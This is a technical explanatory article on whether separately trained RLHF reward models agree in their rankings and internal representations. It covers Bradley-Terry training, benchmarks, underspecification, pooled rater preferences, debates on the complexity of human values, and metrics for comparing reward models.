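# Do independently trained reward models converge? Agreement in rankings and internal representations

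## Reward models and what it means for them to agree

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a language model's answer and returns one number, meant to be higher the more a human rater would like the answer. Developers fit it to human comparisons of answers, then use it in place of the raters, who could never score every answer that a training run produces. Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF in three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that the approach works for games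 and simulated control tasks. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied it to text, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, helped make it standard practice. Lambert describes RLHF as now one of several training stages, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and says it is used for the style of language and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify".

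Whether reward models agree matters because human preferences are hard to quantify. If human values are too intricate for any manageable number of comparisons to pin down, separately trained reward models should agree on comparisons like those in their training data but differ elsewhere, since nothing forces them to fill the gaps in the same way. If preference training instead finds a stable target, so that any competent run arrives at much the same scoring rule, the models should agree even on kinds of answer that no rater has compared. Agreement also matters in practice because developers often treat one good reward model as a substitute for another. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) questions both that habit and the fitness of reward models as proxies for complex human values.

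### Building a reward model

The starting point is a base model, an existing language model. It reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, which many layers rework in turn. A last layer, the unembedding, converts the final activations into a probability for every token that could come next. To make a reward model, developers cut this word predictor off and put a linear layer with a single output in its place. If $h$ stands for the final activations at the end of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the score is

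$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $w$ is a list of weights as long as $h$ and $b$ is a constant. In a typical model $w$ has a few thousand entries, against billions of weights in the rest of the network, and training usually adjusts them all. Most of what a reward model can tell apart in a text therefore depends on features that the base model already had. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, speak of reward models inheriting their representations from the language models they start from.

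Preference data consist of prompts, each with two answers and a label for the better one. The labels come from human raters or another language model, and they are noisy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports significant disagreement even between labellers who understood the task alike and were trying to be consistent. Because of this noise, *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling on accuracy for older human-labelled test sets at 60 to 70 per cent. Some projects ask raters to rank four or more answers at once. Developers can split these rankings into pairs (four answers make six pairs) or use the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the pairwise formula below to whole rankings.

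That pairwise formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ a logistic function of the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Training looks for the weights that make the recorded labels most probable, which comes to minimising the average of

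$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right).$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The formula turns this gap of 1 into a 73 per cent chance that a rater prefers A. The loss is 0.31 if the label is A and 1.31 if it is B. The correction to the two scores is proportional to the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not happen, so it is nearly three times as strong when the label is B (0.73 rather than 0.27). If the label is A and the gap is 3, the loss is only 0.05, and widening the gap further would reduce it little. When raters split on a pair, training pulls the gap towards a compromise. If 73 in 100 prefer A, a gap of 1 fits best and a wider one increases the loss. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to both scores would make no difference. *Unsupervised Multimodal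 Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that such a shift may differ from prompt to prompt.

### What the scores are for

The simpler use is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes $n$ answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model's weights don't change. Because only the top-scoring answer matters, two reward models are interchangeable for this purpose if they pick the same answers, even if their scores are on very different scales. Similar average scores don't guarantee that they will.

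Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the policy's weights towards answers that scored well. Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from sensible text, so developers subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write the objective as

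$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ the starting model and $\lambda$ the price of moving away. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x))$. It is zero when the two models are the same. If every answer the policy writes is twice as probable as it was under the starting model, the KL is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

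Christian and colleagues give the exact solution to this objective, which training only approximates. The ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$, up to a normalising constant. The exponential magnifies small differences between reward models. If one answer scores one point above another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 7 when $\lambda$ is 0.5, and about 22,000 when $\lambda$ is 0.1. If a second reward model scores the same two answers one point apart in the opposite order, its ideal policy shifts their relative probability by the same factor in the other direction.

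In both uses, the reward model scores answers unlike those the raters compared. This is distribution shift, a mismatch between the inputs a model learned from and the inputs it receives in use. Some of the mismatch is there from the start, since the answers in the preference data generally come from a language model other than the policy. The rest comes from optimisation, which favours high-scoring answers and so moves the policy towards regions where the preference data are thin. If raters compared summaries of about thirty words and the policy drifts to sixty, the reward model is extrapolating. The drift is smaller under best-of-n than under reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues cite an upper bound of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ on the KL of best-of-n, or about 1.8 for sixteen samples, and found much higher values under reinforcement learning.

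### What RewardBench measures

Most public claims about the quality of a reward model rely on RewardBench, a benchmark and leaderboard from the Allen Institute for AI. Lambert and colleagues assembled just under 3,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The rejected answer is often worse for a subtle but checkable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact. The reward model scores each answer separately and is correct if it gives the chosen one the higher score, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. The main sections cover ordinary chat, harder chat (trick questions and fluent answers to a slightly different prompt), safety, and reasoning in code and mathematics. Another section, which counts half as much, uses older human-labelled test sets. The best open model in the original paper scored 89.0.

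Benchmarks are less able to distinguish models that score near the maximum, so Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unused questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing earns 25 per cent. The six domains are factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the question) and ties. Ties are questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these questions, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring any of the right ones. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version.

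These benchmark scores predict a reward model's usefulness fairly well for best-of-n sampling, but much less well for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 candidate answers on standard tests, and the resulting performance correlated at 0.87 with the benchmark score. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, some high scorers gave poor results, especially when the reward model and the policy started from different models. The benchmark measures each reward model's accuracy separately on a fixed set of clear-cut cases, so the leaderboard does not show whether two models with the same score make mistakes on the same prompts.

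### What "independently trained" can mean

Two reward models can be separate in several ways, and a finding about one kind of separation does not carry over to the others.

The smallest change between two reward models is a different fine-tuning seed. The models share a base model and preference data, and differ only in the random choices made in preference training, such as the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the comparisons. Both models therefore start with the same internal features.

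Changing the pretraining seed makes the models differ from an earlier stage of training. The base models share an architecture and a training recipe, but they start from different random weights and see different samples of the same text. Few groups can afford to pretrain several language models from scratch. Eisenstein and colleagues did it with T5, an older and smaller family of Google models, and released the checkpoints.

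Training on different preference data can mean using a second sample from the same raters or, in a much larger change, an entirely different collection. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic trained two reward models on non-overlapping parts of one collection so that they could train a policy against one and evaluate it with the other. A different collection can have different prompts, raters and instructions, and so a different idea of a good answer. How large a change this is overall is debatable, because it changes the stated target more than a different pretraining seed does but can leave the base model the same.

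Reward models built on different base model families, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, differ the most. Their architecture, pretraining text, token vocabulary and later tuning all differ, even if their preference data are identical. Released reward models usually differ in several respects at once, so it is hard to tell which difference caused a disagreement between them. They can also be less varied than they appear. The ten leading models that Christian, Kirk and colleagues examined came from five developers but only two base model families.

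Separately trained reward models are not statistically independent. Base models from rival companies learn from overlapping portions of the public web, and preference datasets overlap both in content and in how they are labelled. Malik and colleagues used two such datasets for training. One has 270,000 comparisons labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other has 80,000 selected from existing preference datasets. Any two reward models trained on GPT-4o's labels in effect share a rater, so agreement between them may reflect GPT-4o's labelling tendencies as much as human preferences.

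### Three levels of agreement

"Agree", like "independent", can mean several things. In the weakest sense, two reward models agree if they are about equally accurate on held-out labels, meaning comparisons that come from the same source as the training data but that the developers did not train on. Two models that each get 70 per cent of pairwise labels right could rank anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of the pairs the same way. If their errors were independent, they would rank 58 per cent the same way.

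Agreement on the ranking of new answers is a stronger condition. Two reward models meet it if they put the same new answers to a prompt in the same order, and checking this requires no human labels. This is the level of agreement that matters for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning, and it depends on where the answers come from. Two reward models may rank a base model's ordinary output almost identically but disagree on the output of a policy trained against one of them.

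The last level concerns representation geometry, the pattern of distances and directions among a model's internal activations for a set of inputs. Two reward models agree at this level if they represent the same texts as near to or far from one another, even if they score them differently. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) distinguish this representational similarity from functional similarity, the similarity of outputs, and warn that neither guarantees the other. Two networks can produce similar outputs using different features. They could also arrange every answer in the same pattern and still rank the answers differently, because a reward model's score depends on a single direction in its final activations, the weights $w$, and that direction can differ between models.

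## What preference data can determine, and what agreement could show

One can expect separately trained reward models to agree only where their training data determine the reward, and even unlimited comparisons leave much of it undetermined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward function partially identifiable when other reward functions would have produced exactly the same data. The paper treats this ambiguity as harmless for a given use if any two reward functions that produce the same data also lead to the same result, such as the same best policy. Otherwise, the result can depend on which reward function a learner ends up with, and something other than the data determines that.

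### A free constant for every prompt

The mildest ambiguity concerns the level of the scores. Take a reward function $r$ and add any amount $C(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$. Since the loss depends only on the gap between two answers, the constant drops out:

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = [r(x,y_1) + C(x)] - [r(x,y_2) + C(x)] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Adding $C(x)$ to the reward doesn't change any predicted probability or the answer that best-of-n sampling picks. It also doesn't change the ideal policy under reinforcement learning, because the factor $e^{C(x)/\lambda}$ multiplies the weight of every answer to the prompt and the normalising constant cancels it.

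The constant can matter when an ensemble combines the scores of several models. Suppose an ensemble ranks answers by their lowest score from any member. One member scores answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and the other scores them at 0.5 and 2. The lowest scores are 0.5 for A and 0 for B, so the ensemble picks A. Adding 10 to both of the first member's scores changes none of its preferences, but the lowest scores become 0.5 and 2, so the ensemble picks B. The constant can change a ranking by median in the same way, but not a ranking by plain average, because it raises both answers' averages equally.

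Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with the problem by adding a penalty to the loss $\mathcal{L}(r)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(r) = \mathcal{L}(r) + \eta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\right)^2\right],$$

where $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected answers and $\eta$ is a small positive number. For a prompt with one compared pair, the penalty vanishes when the two scores sum to zero. Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 become 0.5 and −0.5, and the gap of 1 survives. On prompts outside the training data, the levels line up only as far as the models have learned to centre their scores in the same way.

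In theory, preference data constrains the spread of the scores more than their level, because any given split among raters fits one gap between scores best. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of the Bradley-Terry kind reveal how much better one option is than another, whereas perfectly consistent comparisons may reveal only the order. They warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited labels for each pair. If each pair has only one label and the network is flexible enough to get every label right, widening all the gaps keeps lowering the loss, so the spread depends on when the developers stop training. Two reward models can therefore have very different score ranges even if they rank all answers in the same order.

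### Answers that nobody compared

A much larger freedom concerns answers that the preference data do not cover. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, rewrite the Bradley-Terry loss in a form that makes this plain:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \text{constant} + Z\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_r)\right].$$

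Here $p$ is the actual chance that a rater prefers one answer in the pair, $p_r$ is the chance the reward model predicts, and $Z$ is a positive number that does not depend on the model. The average weights each pair by how often raters compared it. A pair that nobody compared has weight zero, so a reward model can rank its answers either way without changing the average. Even with unlimited data and preferences that a Bradley-Terry model can express exactly, the guarantee covers only the compared pairs.

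If raters compared A with B and B with C, the score gaps within those pairs determine the gap between A and C. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical condition that chains of comparisons must connect all the items. If raters compared A with B and C with D but never compared an answer from one pair with an answer from the other, adding 5 to the scores of both C and D would fit the data just as well. Preference data for language models consist largely of such disconnected groups, often a single pair of answers to a prompt that appears nowhere else. If a reward model were a table with a separate entry for every answer, it would learn almost nothing about new answers.

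A reward model's features let it apply what it learns from one group of compared answers to other groups never compared with it. If $r = w \cdot \phi$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is the final activations and $w$ is the output weights, the reward gap between two answers is $w \cdot (\phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2))$, so every comparison is evidence about the same $w$. But if the activations of compared answers never differ along some direction $u$, then $w + cu$ fits the data exactly as well as $w$ for any number $c$. For example, if both answers in every training pair are in English, the comparisons cannot determine the weight on a feature for the answer's language. Two reward models could then be equally accurate on held-out English pairs and disagree every time a policy produces an English answer and a French answer to the same prompt.

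Real data rarely leave a direction wholly untouched, and the practical trouble comes from directions that hardly vary. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call the connectivity degree:

$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \inf_{f,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\left[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}\left[f - g\right]}.$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two scoring rules the network could learn, and $\Delta f$ is the gap between the scores $f$ gives two answers. The numerator measures how much the two rules differ on the training comparisons, and the denominator measures how much they differ on the answers of interest, ignoring any constant per prompt. A value near zero means that the network could learn two rules that the training data can barely distinguish but that score the answers of interest differently. Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper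 bound, proportional to $1/\lambda_{\text{conn}}$, on the expected error in a learned reward model's score gaps.

They also computed connectivity for real data. They trained linear output layers on frozen activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets, and tested them on prompts from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Training on SHP gave a connectivity of 15.1 (in units of one ten-thousandth) and 78.4 per cent accuracy. HH-RLHF, which leans more towards safety, gave 3.3 and 74.0 per cent. That fits the theory, but PKU-SafeRLHF gave 74.8 per cent accuracy with a connectivity of only 0.85, and UltraFeedback itself gave the highest accuracy, 82.2 per cent, with less connectivity than SHP and larger gaps between answers. Four datasets are too few to establish a relationship. The test labels also came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2,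 so "accuracy" here means agreement with that model.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general phenomenon in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Which model it produces depends on incidental choices, such as the random seed. They found models in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health-record prediction that performed equally well on held-out data but differently on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe one particular behaviour.

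They distinguish this from what they call structural failure, where the training data favour the wrong rule. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink does predict the label in the training images, so training rewards using it, and retraining from another seed would reproduce the defect. Retrained models with a structural failure all make the same error instead of varying as they do under underspecification, so a researcher who checks only whether the models agree cannot distinguish the failure from success.

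Where preference data do not determine the learned reward, systematic influences other than the data can. Skalse and colleagues point out that when a learned reward is used in situations very different from those in training, it depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias, which is its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Much of a reward model's inductive bias comes from its base model, so two reward models with the same base model may agree about answers on which their preference data have no bearing.

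### Equal scores from unequal representations

Suppose two reward models do give every answer the same score. Their internal representations can still differ without limit, as one can see from $r = w \cdot \phi$. Let $A$ be any invertible matrix, and replace the activations by $\phi' = A\phi$ and the output weights by $w' = (A^{-1})^{\top} w$. Then

$$w' \cdot \phi' = w^{\top} A^{-1} A\, \phi = w \cdot \phi.$$

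The scores are identical, but the relative distances between the activations change unless $A$ only rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales them. For example, suppose three answers have activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and $w = (2, 1)$, so their scores are 2, 1 and 0. The first two answers are both at distance 1 from the third. If we stretch the second coordinate tenfold and divide its weight by ten, the scores stay the same, but the second answer is now ten times as far from the third as the first is.

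Adding $v(x,y)$ to the activations $\phi(x,y)$ also leaves the scores unchanged, whatever $v$ encodes, as long as $v$ is at right angles to $w$ for every input, so that $w \cdot v(x,y) = 0$. With 4,096 activations, the score depends only on the direction of $w$, which leaves 4,095 other directions that don't affect it. One reward model might encode an answer's topic in detail in those directions while another does not, and comparing their scores would not reveal the difference.

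So ranking agreement places almost no mathematical constraint on representation geometry. If separately trained reward models do have similar geometry, the cause must be the base models or the way gradient training changes activations. Researchers could not infer this similarity from the scores, so it would be a separate finding.

### Raters who disagree

Everything so far assumes that the labels reflect one set of preferences. Developers normally pool labels from many people, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, examine what a reward model learns from pooled labels. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instruction the rater received. For example, Anthropic's HH-RLHF data contain one part in which raters chose the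 more helpful answer and another in which they chose the less harmful one, and a reward model trained on both parts is not given the instruction that applied to each choice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant and the other 20 per cent gain 20 units, including the information is better by 3.2 units on average. But a comparison records only which answer someone preferred, not how much value they gained or lost. Eighty per cent of the labels would favour the answer without the information, so the Bradley-Terry fit would score the answer with it $\log 4$, or about 1.4 points, lower.

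With more than two answers, which of two answers scores higher can depend on what else is in the pool. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited labels on uniformly chosen pairs and a small penalty on large scores, Bradley-Terry training orders answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the others in the pool. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. If the pool contains only A and B, A wins 60 per cent of the time and scores higher. If the pool also contains C, B scores higher, although no rater has changed their mind. A still wins 60 per cent of the time against each rival, but B wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, an average of 70. Two developers could therefore hire the same people, collect unlimited labels, and still train reward models that disagree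 about A and B, because they drew their candidate answers from different language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooling people's labels does not recover a neutral "human preference", and that the learned score summarises a rule for combining people's views which depends on the sampling of pairs, the label model and the loss.

Pairwise labels may not even reveal that the raters are divided. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more answers. For example, if half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if all the raters were indifferent and answered at random. A full ranking from each rater would distinguish the two cases, because the divided raters would produce only two of the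 six possible orders.

Pooled preferences can also run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, although every individual is consistent. No single score can reproduce that. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, ask how much it costs, and how the cost depends on what the reward model can tell apart. They split the excess loss, meaning the loss above that of a predictor that knows every pooled preference exactly, into two parts. One part comes from answers that the representation lumps together even though raters treat them differently. The other comes from preferences that remain visible but that no single score can fit. Their main bound is

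$$\text{excess loss} \;\ge\; 2e_d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, m^2 q_d.$$

The term $e_d$ is the average squared error from lumping answers together under a representation with $d$ dimensions. The term $q_d$ is the weighted probability that three random answers form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability at least $\frac{1}{2} + \delta$. Cycles that contain a lopsided pair get less weight. The factor $m = \log\frac{1+2\delta}{1-2\delta}$ grows with $\delta$. The bound applies to rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than the pooled preferences.

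Suppose three answers are equally common and each beats the next in a cycle with probability 2/3. By symmetry, the best single score is a three-way tie, which predicts 1/2 for every pair. When pairs are drawn at random with repeats allowed, the excess loss is about 0.038, and the bound guarantees at least 0.012. A representation that merges two of the answers removes the cycle, but the loss then appears in the lumping term.

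Dong and colleagues conclude that a richer representation can be worse. In their experiments on synthetic preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot comparisons, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. This minimum probably reflects how the scores were fitted. A finer representation that keeps all the distinctions of a coarse one allows every scoring rule the coarse one allows, so with unlimited data and an unrestricted output layer, the lowest attainable total loss cannot rise as the representation gets richer. The secure part of their result is that better features cannot remove the misfit where pooled preferences form cycles.

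Reward models can still converge. Pukdee and colleagues generated synthetic preferences that no Bradley-Terry model can express and trained reward models on growing samples. The learned scores approached a single best compromise, and their typical error relative to it fell from 0.25 at 128 comparisons to 0.07 at 131,072. But the error in predicted preferences was still 0.066, compared with 0.028 when a Bradley-Terry model was adequate. Separately trained reward models can therefore agree closely on a ranking that none of the raters holds, and that would have been different if the developers had compared different answers.

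### Four explanations of agreement

Suppose researchers find that separately trained reward models rank new answers alike. Four explanations deserve a hearing, and several may be true at once.

Reward models may agree because they have all learned a real quality of answers, one that raters recognise and any competent learner would recover from their labels. They may instead agree because common pretraining text gave their base models similar associations, such as between a formal tone and expertise, before they saw any comparisons. The labels may also contain shared cues. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, each reward model learns to reward length, much as the skin-lesion network learned to use ink. Finally, nearly all developers use the same pairwise loss, train the model to give each answer a single score and give raters similar guidelines, which may push models towards the same compromises.

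| Explanation | Ordinary inputs | Inputs where cue and quality conflict | Models of different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common target | High agreement | High agreement, on the better answer | Agreement persists, even with new raters who value the same things |
| Common pretraining text | High agreement | Agreement on whichever answer the text's associations favour | Agreement weakens as the pretraining text differs |
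| Shared cues in the labels | High agreement | High agreement, on the answer with the cue | Agreement persists if the labels share the cue, and weakens if they do not |
| Common training design | High agreement | Agreement where the design forces the same compromise | Agreement persists, but weakens for judges trained in another way |

Ordinary inputs are useless for choosing between the four, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a common target and a shared cue both predict that two reward models will agree on 90 per cent of pairs, and suppose that if each model had filled the gaps in its own idiosyncratic way, they would agree on 50 per cent. The models then agree on 9 pairs out of 10. The target and cue explanations give this result exactly the same probability, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the observation leaves their relative standing where it was. Against idiosyncratic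 learning the ratio is

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^{9} \times \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 40.$$

Someone who starts with equal probabilities for the three explanations should end with about 49 per cent for the target, 49 per cent for the cue and 1 per cent for idiosyncratic learning.

Even the case against idiosyncratic learning depends on the choice of inputs. The 50 per cent figure makes sense for answers that training had no bearing on. On held-out pairs like those in the training data, two reward models that are each 90 per cent accurate would agree 82 per cent of the time if their errors were independent. Using 0.82 as the probability of agreement and 0.18 as the probability of disagreement, instead of 0.5 for each, lowers the ratio from 40 to about 1.3, so high agreement on such pairs is almost no evidence against idiosyncratic learning.

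Separating a target from a cue requires pairs in which they conflict, such as a short correct answer against a long wrong one, and knowledge of which answer is better. The agreement rate may again be 90 per cent under both explanations, but the answer the models usually choose differs. Suppose the target explanation predicts that the models choose the correct answer 70 per cent of the time and the cue explanation predicts 30 per cent. If the pairs are independent, 8 correct choices in 10 favour the target by $(0.7/0.3)^6$, or about 160 to 1. However, ten pairs that all pit length against correctness may amount to little more than one observation about length, and they cannot rule out a cue that nobody tested.

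Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement. When two reward models rank a pair of responses in opposite orders, at least one of them fails to match any target they were supposed to share. The exception is a pair on which the raters are evenly split, where there may be no right order.

### Are human values the sort of thing learners converge on?

The technical question is related to an older dispute about human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, defends two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, *complexity of value*, is that no short formula can capture human values, so an AI that had to do right without looking at humans any further would need preferences containing a large amount of information. The second, from the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, is that losing some of that information could be disastrous. The essay argues that a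 future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" would contain almost nothing of worth, because human value has several dimensions and losing just one could ruin the whole.

A label marking the better of two answers carries at most one bit of information. The labels on the 44,000 comparisons in the helpfulness dataset that Eisenstein and colleagues used therefore carry at most 44,000 bits, or about 5.5 kilobytes. If human values are anything like as complex as Yudkowsky holds, almost all of the detail in a good reward model must already be in the base model, and the labels can only select from it. If those values are also fragile, a mistake in the selection could be disastrous once a powerful system optimises hard for the resulting reward model.

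According to a reply to the fragility claim in the forum discussion *On the fragility of values*, values are fragile while someone is defining them but fairly robust afterwards, because a system that maximises the sum of fully specified human values and some alien goal would still produce a good world if satisfying the human values takes few resources. One participant thought even this conceded too much, since a thing can be plentiful without anyone maximising it, as carbon dioxide is today. Autonomy, for example, might survive being left out of a list of ultimate values because it is useful for so much else. The distinction between adding an alien goal and omitting a human value also applies to reward models. Gaps in the preference data are omissions, which are dangerous even according to the reply, and it is unknown whether by-products would make up for them.

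John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described a more hopeful view in posts from 2020 and 2021. His natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the observation that most details of a system don't affect things far away from it. Someone outside a container of gas needs to know its temperature and pressure but can ignore the position of each molecule. Such summaries are properties of the world, so Wentworth expects many kinds of learners, human or artificial, to arrive at roughly the same ones. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis makes a related claim about the internal geometry of neural networks. If human values or answer quality are summaries of this sort, every capable base model will already contain the concept, and a few thousand comparisons could be enough to identify it. Intricate values would then not be a major obstacle to convergence.

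The best reply is that the labels have to distinguish real quality from similar concepts. "What this rater would approve of", "sounds confident" and "long and well organised" are also natural summaries of the labels. Where raters make systematic mistakes, their approval predicts the labels better than real quality does, so a learner with excellent concepts is even more likely to settle on approval. Reward models could therefore converge on the wrong concept even if Wentworth's hypothesis about concepts is correct.

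Experiments can therefore provide evidence against either side without settling the dispute. If changing only the random seed changes which unfamiliar answers a reward model prefers, then the labels and the base model together did not determine a single concept. That counts against the hopeful picture, at least for models of that scale, though its defenders can reply that larger models would have sharper concepts. If reward models from different families and different raters agree on unfamiliar answers and prefer the better ones, it is hard to maintain that training fills the gaps arbitrarily. Such agreement would not refute Yudkowsky's claim about fragility, because many reward models can leave out the same thing.

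## How agreement between reward models is measured

Researchers compare reward models by their scores or their internal activations. Every measure ignores something, and two reasonable measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of models.

### Comparing rankings

The simplest measure is pairwise agreement, the share of answer pairs that two reward models $r_A$ and $r_B$ put in the same order:

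$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\mathrm{sign}(\Delta_i r_A) = \mathrm{sign}(\Delta_i r_B)\,\right].$$

Here $\Delta_i r$ is the difference between a model's two scores in pair $i$, and the bracket equals 1 if the signs match and 0 if they don't. The formula ignores the size of the differences. Two models that score a pair as nearly tied, with differences of 0.01 and −0.01, disagree as much as two models with differences of 5 and −5. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) draws the same distinction between two training losses. The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the strength of a predicted preference, while a simpler 0–1 loss depends only on its direction.

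Kendall's correlation applies the same count to a whole ranking. If $C$ is the number of pairs in the same order and $D$ the number in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

which without ties is twice the pairwise agreement minus one. Spearman's correlation uses positions instead. For $n$ untied answers, with $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of answer $i$,

$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

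Kendall's $\tau$ and Spearman's $\rho_s$ are both 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Because Spearman's formula squares the differences in rank, it penalises one large move more than several small ones that add up to the same distance. Suppose model B ranks five answers as model A does, except that A's top answer comes last. Six of the ten pairs keep their order, so $\tau$ is 0.2, but $\rho_s$ is 0. If B instead swaps A's top two answers, $\tau$ is 0.8 and $\rho_s$ is 0.9. Swapping the bottom two gives the same values, although only the swap at the top changes which answer best-of-five sampling returns.

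Computing these correlations within each prompt and then averaging them avoids two problems with pooling all answers. Each model's scores can shift by an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so a pooled correlation can be low even when two models rank every prompt's answers identically. It can also be high merely because both models give low scores to answers on the same difficult prompts.

Top-1 agreement is the measure closest to best-of-n sampling. Over $M$ prompts with $n$ answers each, it is

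$$\text{top-1} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_y r_A(x,y) = \arg\max_y r_B(x,y)\right].$$

Two models that choose at random among $n$ answers agree $1/n$ of the time, so 40 per cent agreement is worse than chance for two answers and more than six times chance for sixteen. Top-1 agreement ignores the order of all the other answers. It also counts a disagreement over two near-equal answers the same as one over a good answer and a bad one. It therefore helps to also report how much lower model A scores model B's favourite answer than its own favourite.

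### A distance between reward functions

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, wanted a distance that would be zero for reward functions that always lead to the same best policy. They designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, for settings such as games and robotics, where a system collects reward at every step. In those settings a designer can add a bonus for entering a state and take it back on leaving without changing which policy is best. EPIC first converts each reward function to a standard form in which such bonuses cancel, and then computes

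$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two standardised rewards over a chosen collection of situations, the coverage distribution. For a reward model that scores one answer to one prompt, the natural counterpart of the first step is to subtract the model's average score for that prompt, which removes the free constant $C(x)$.

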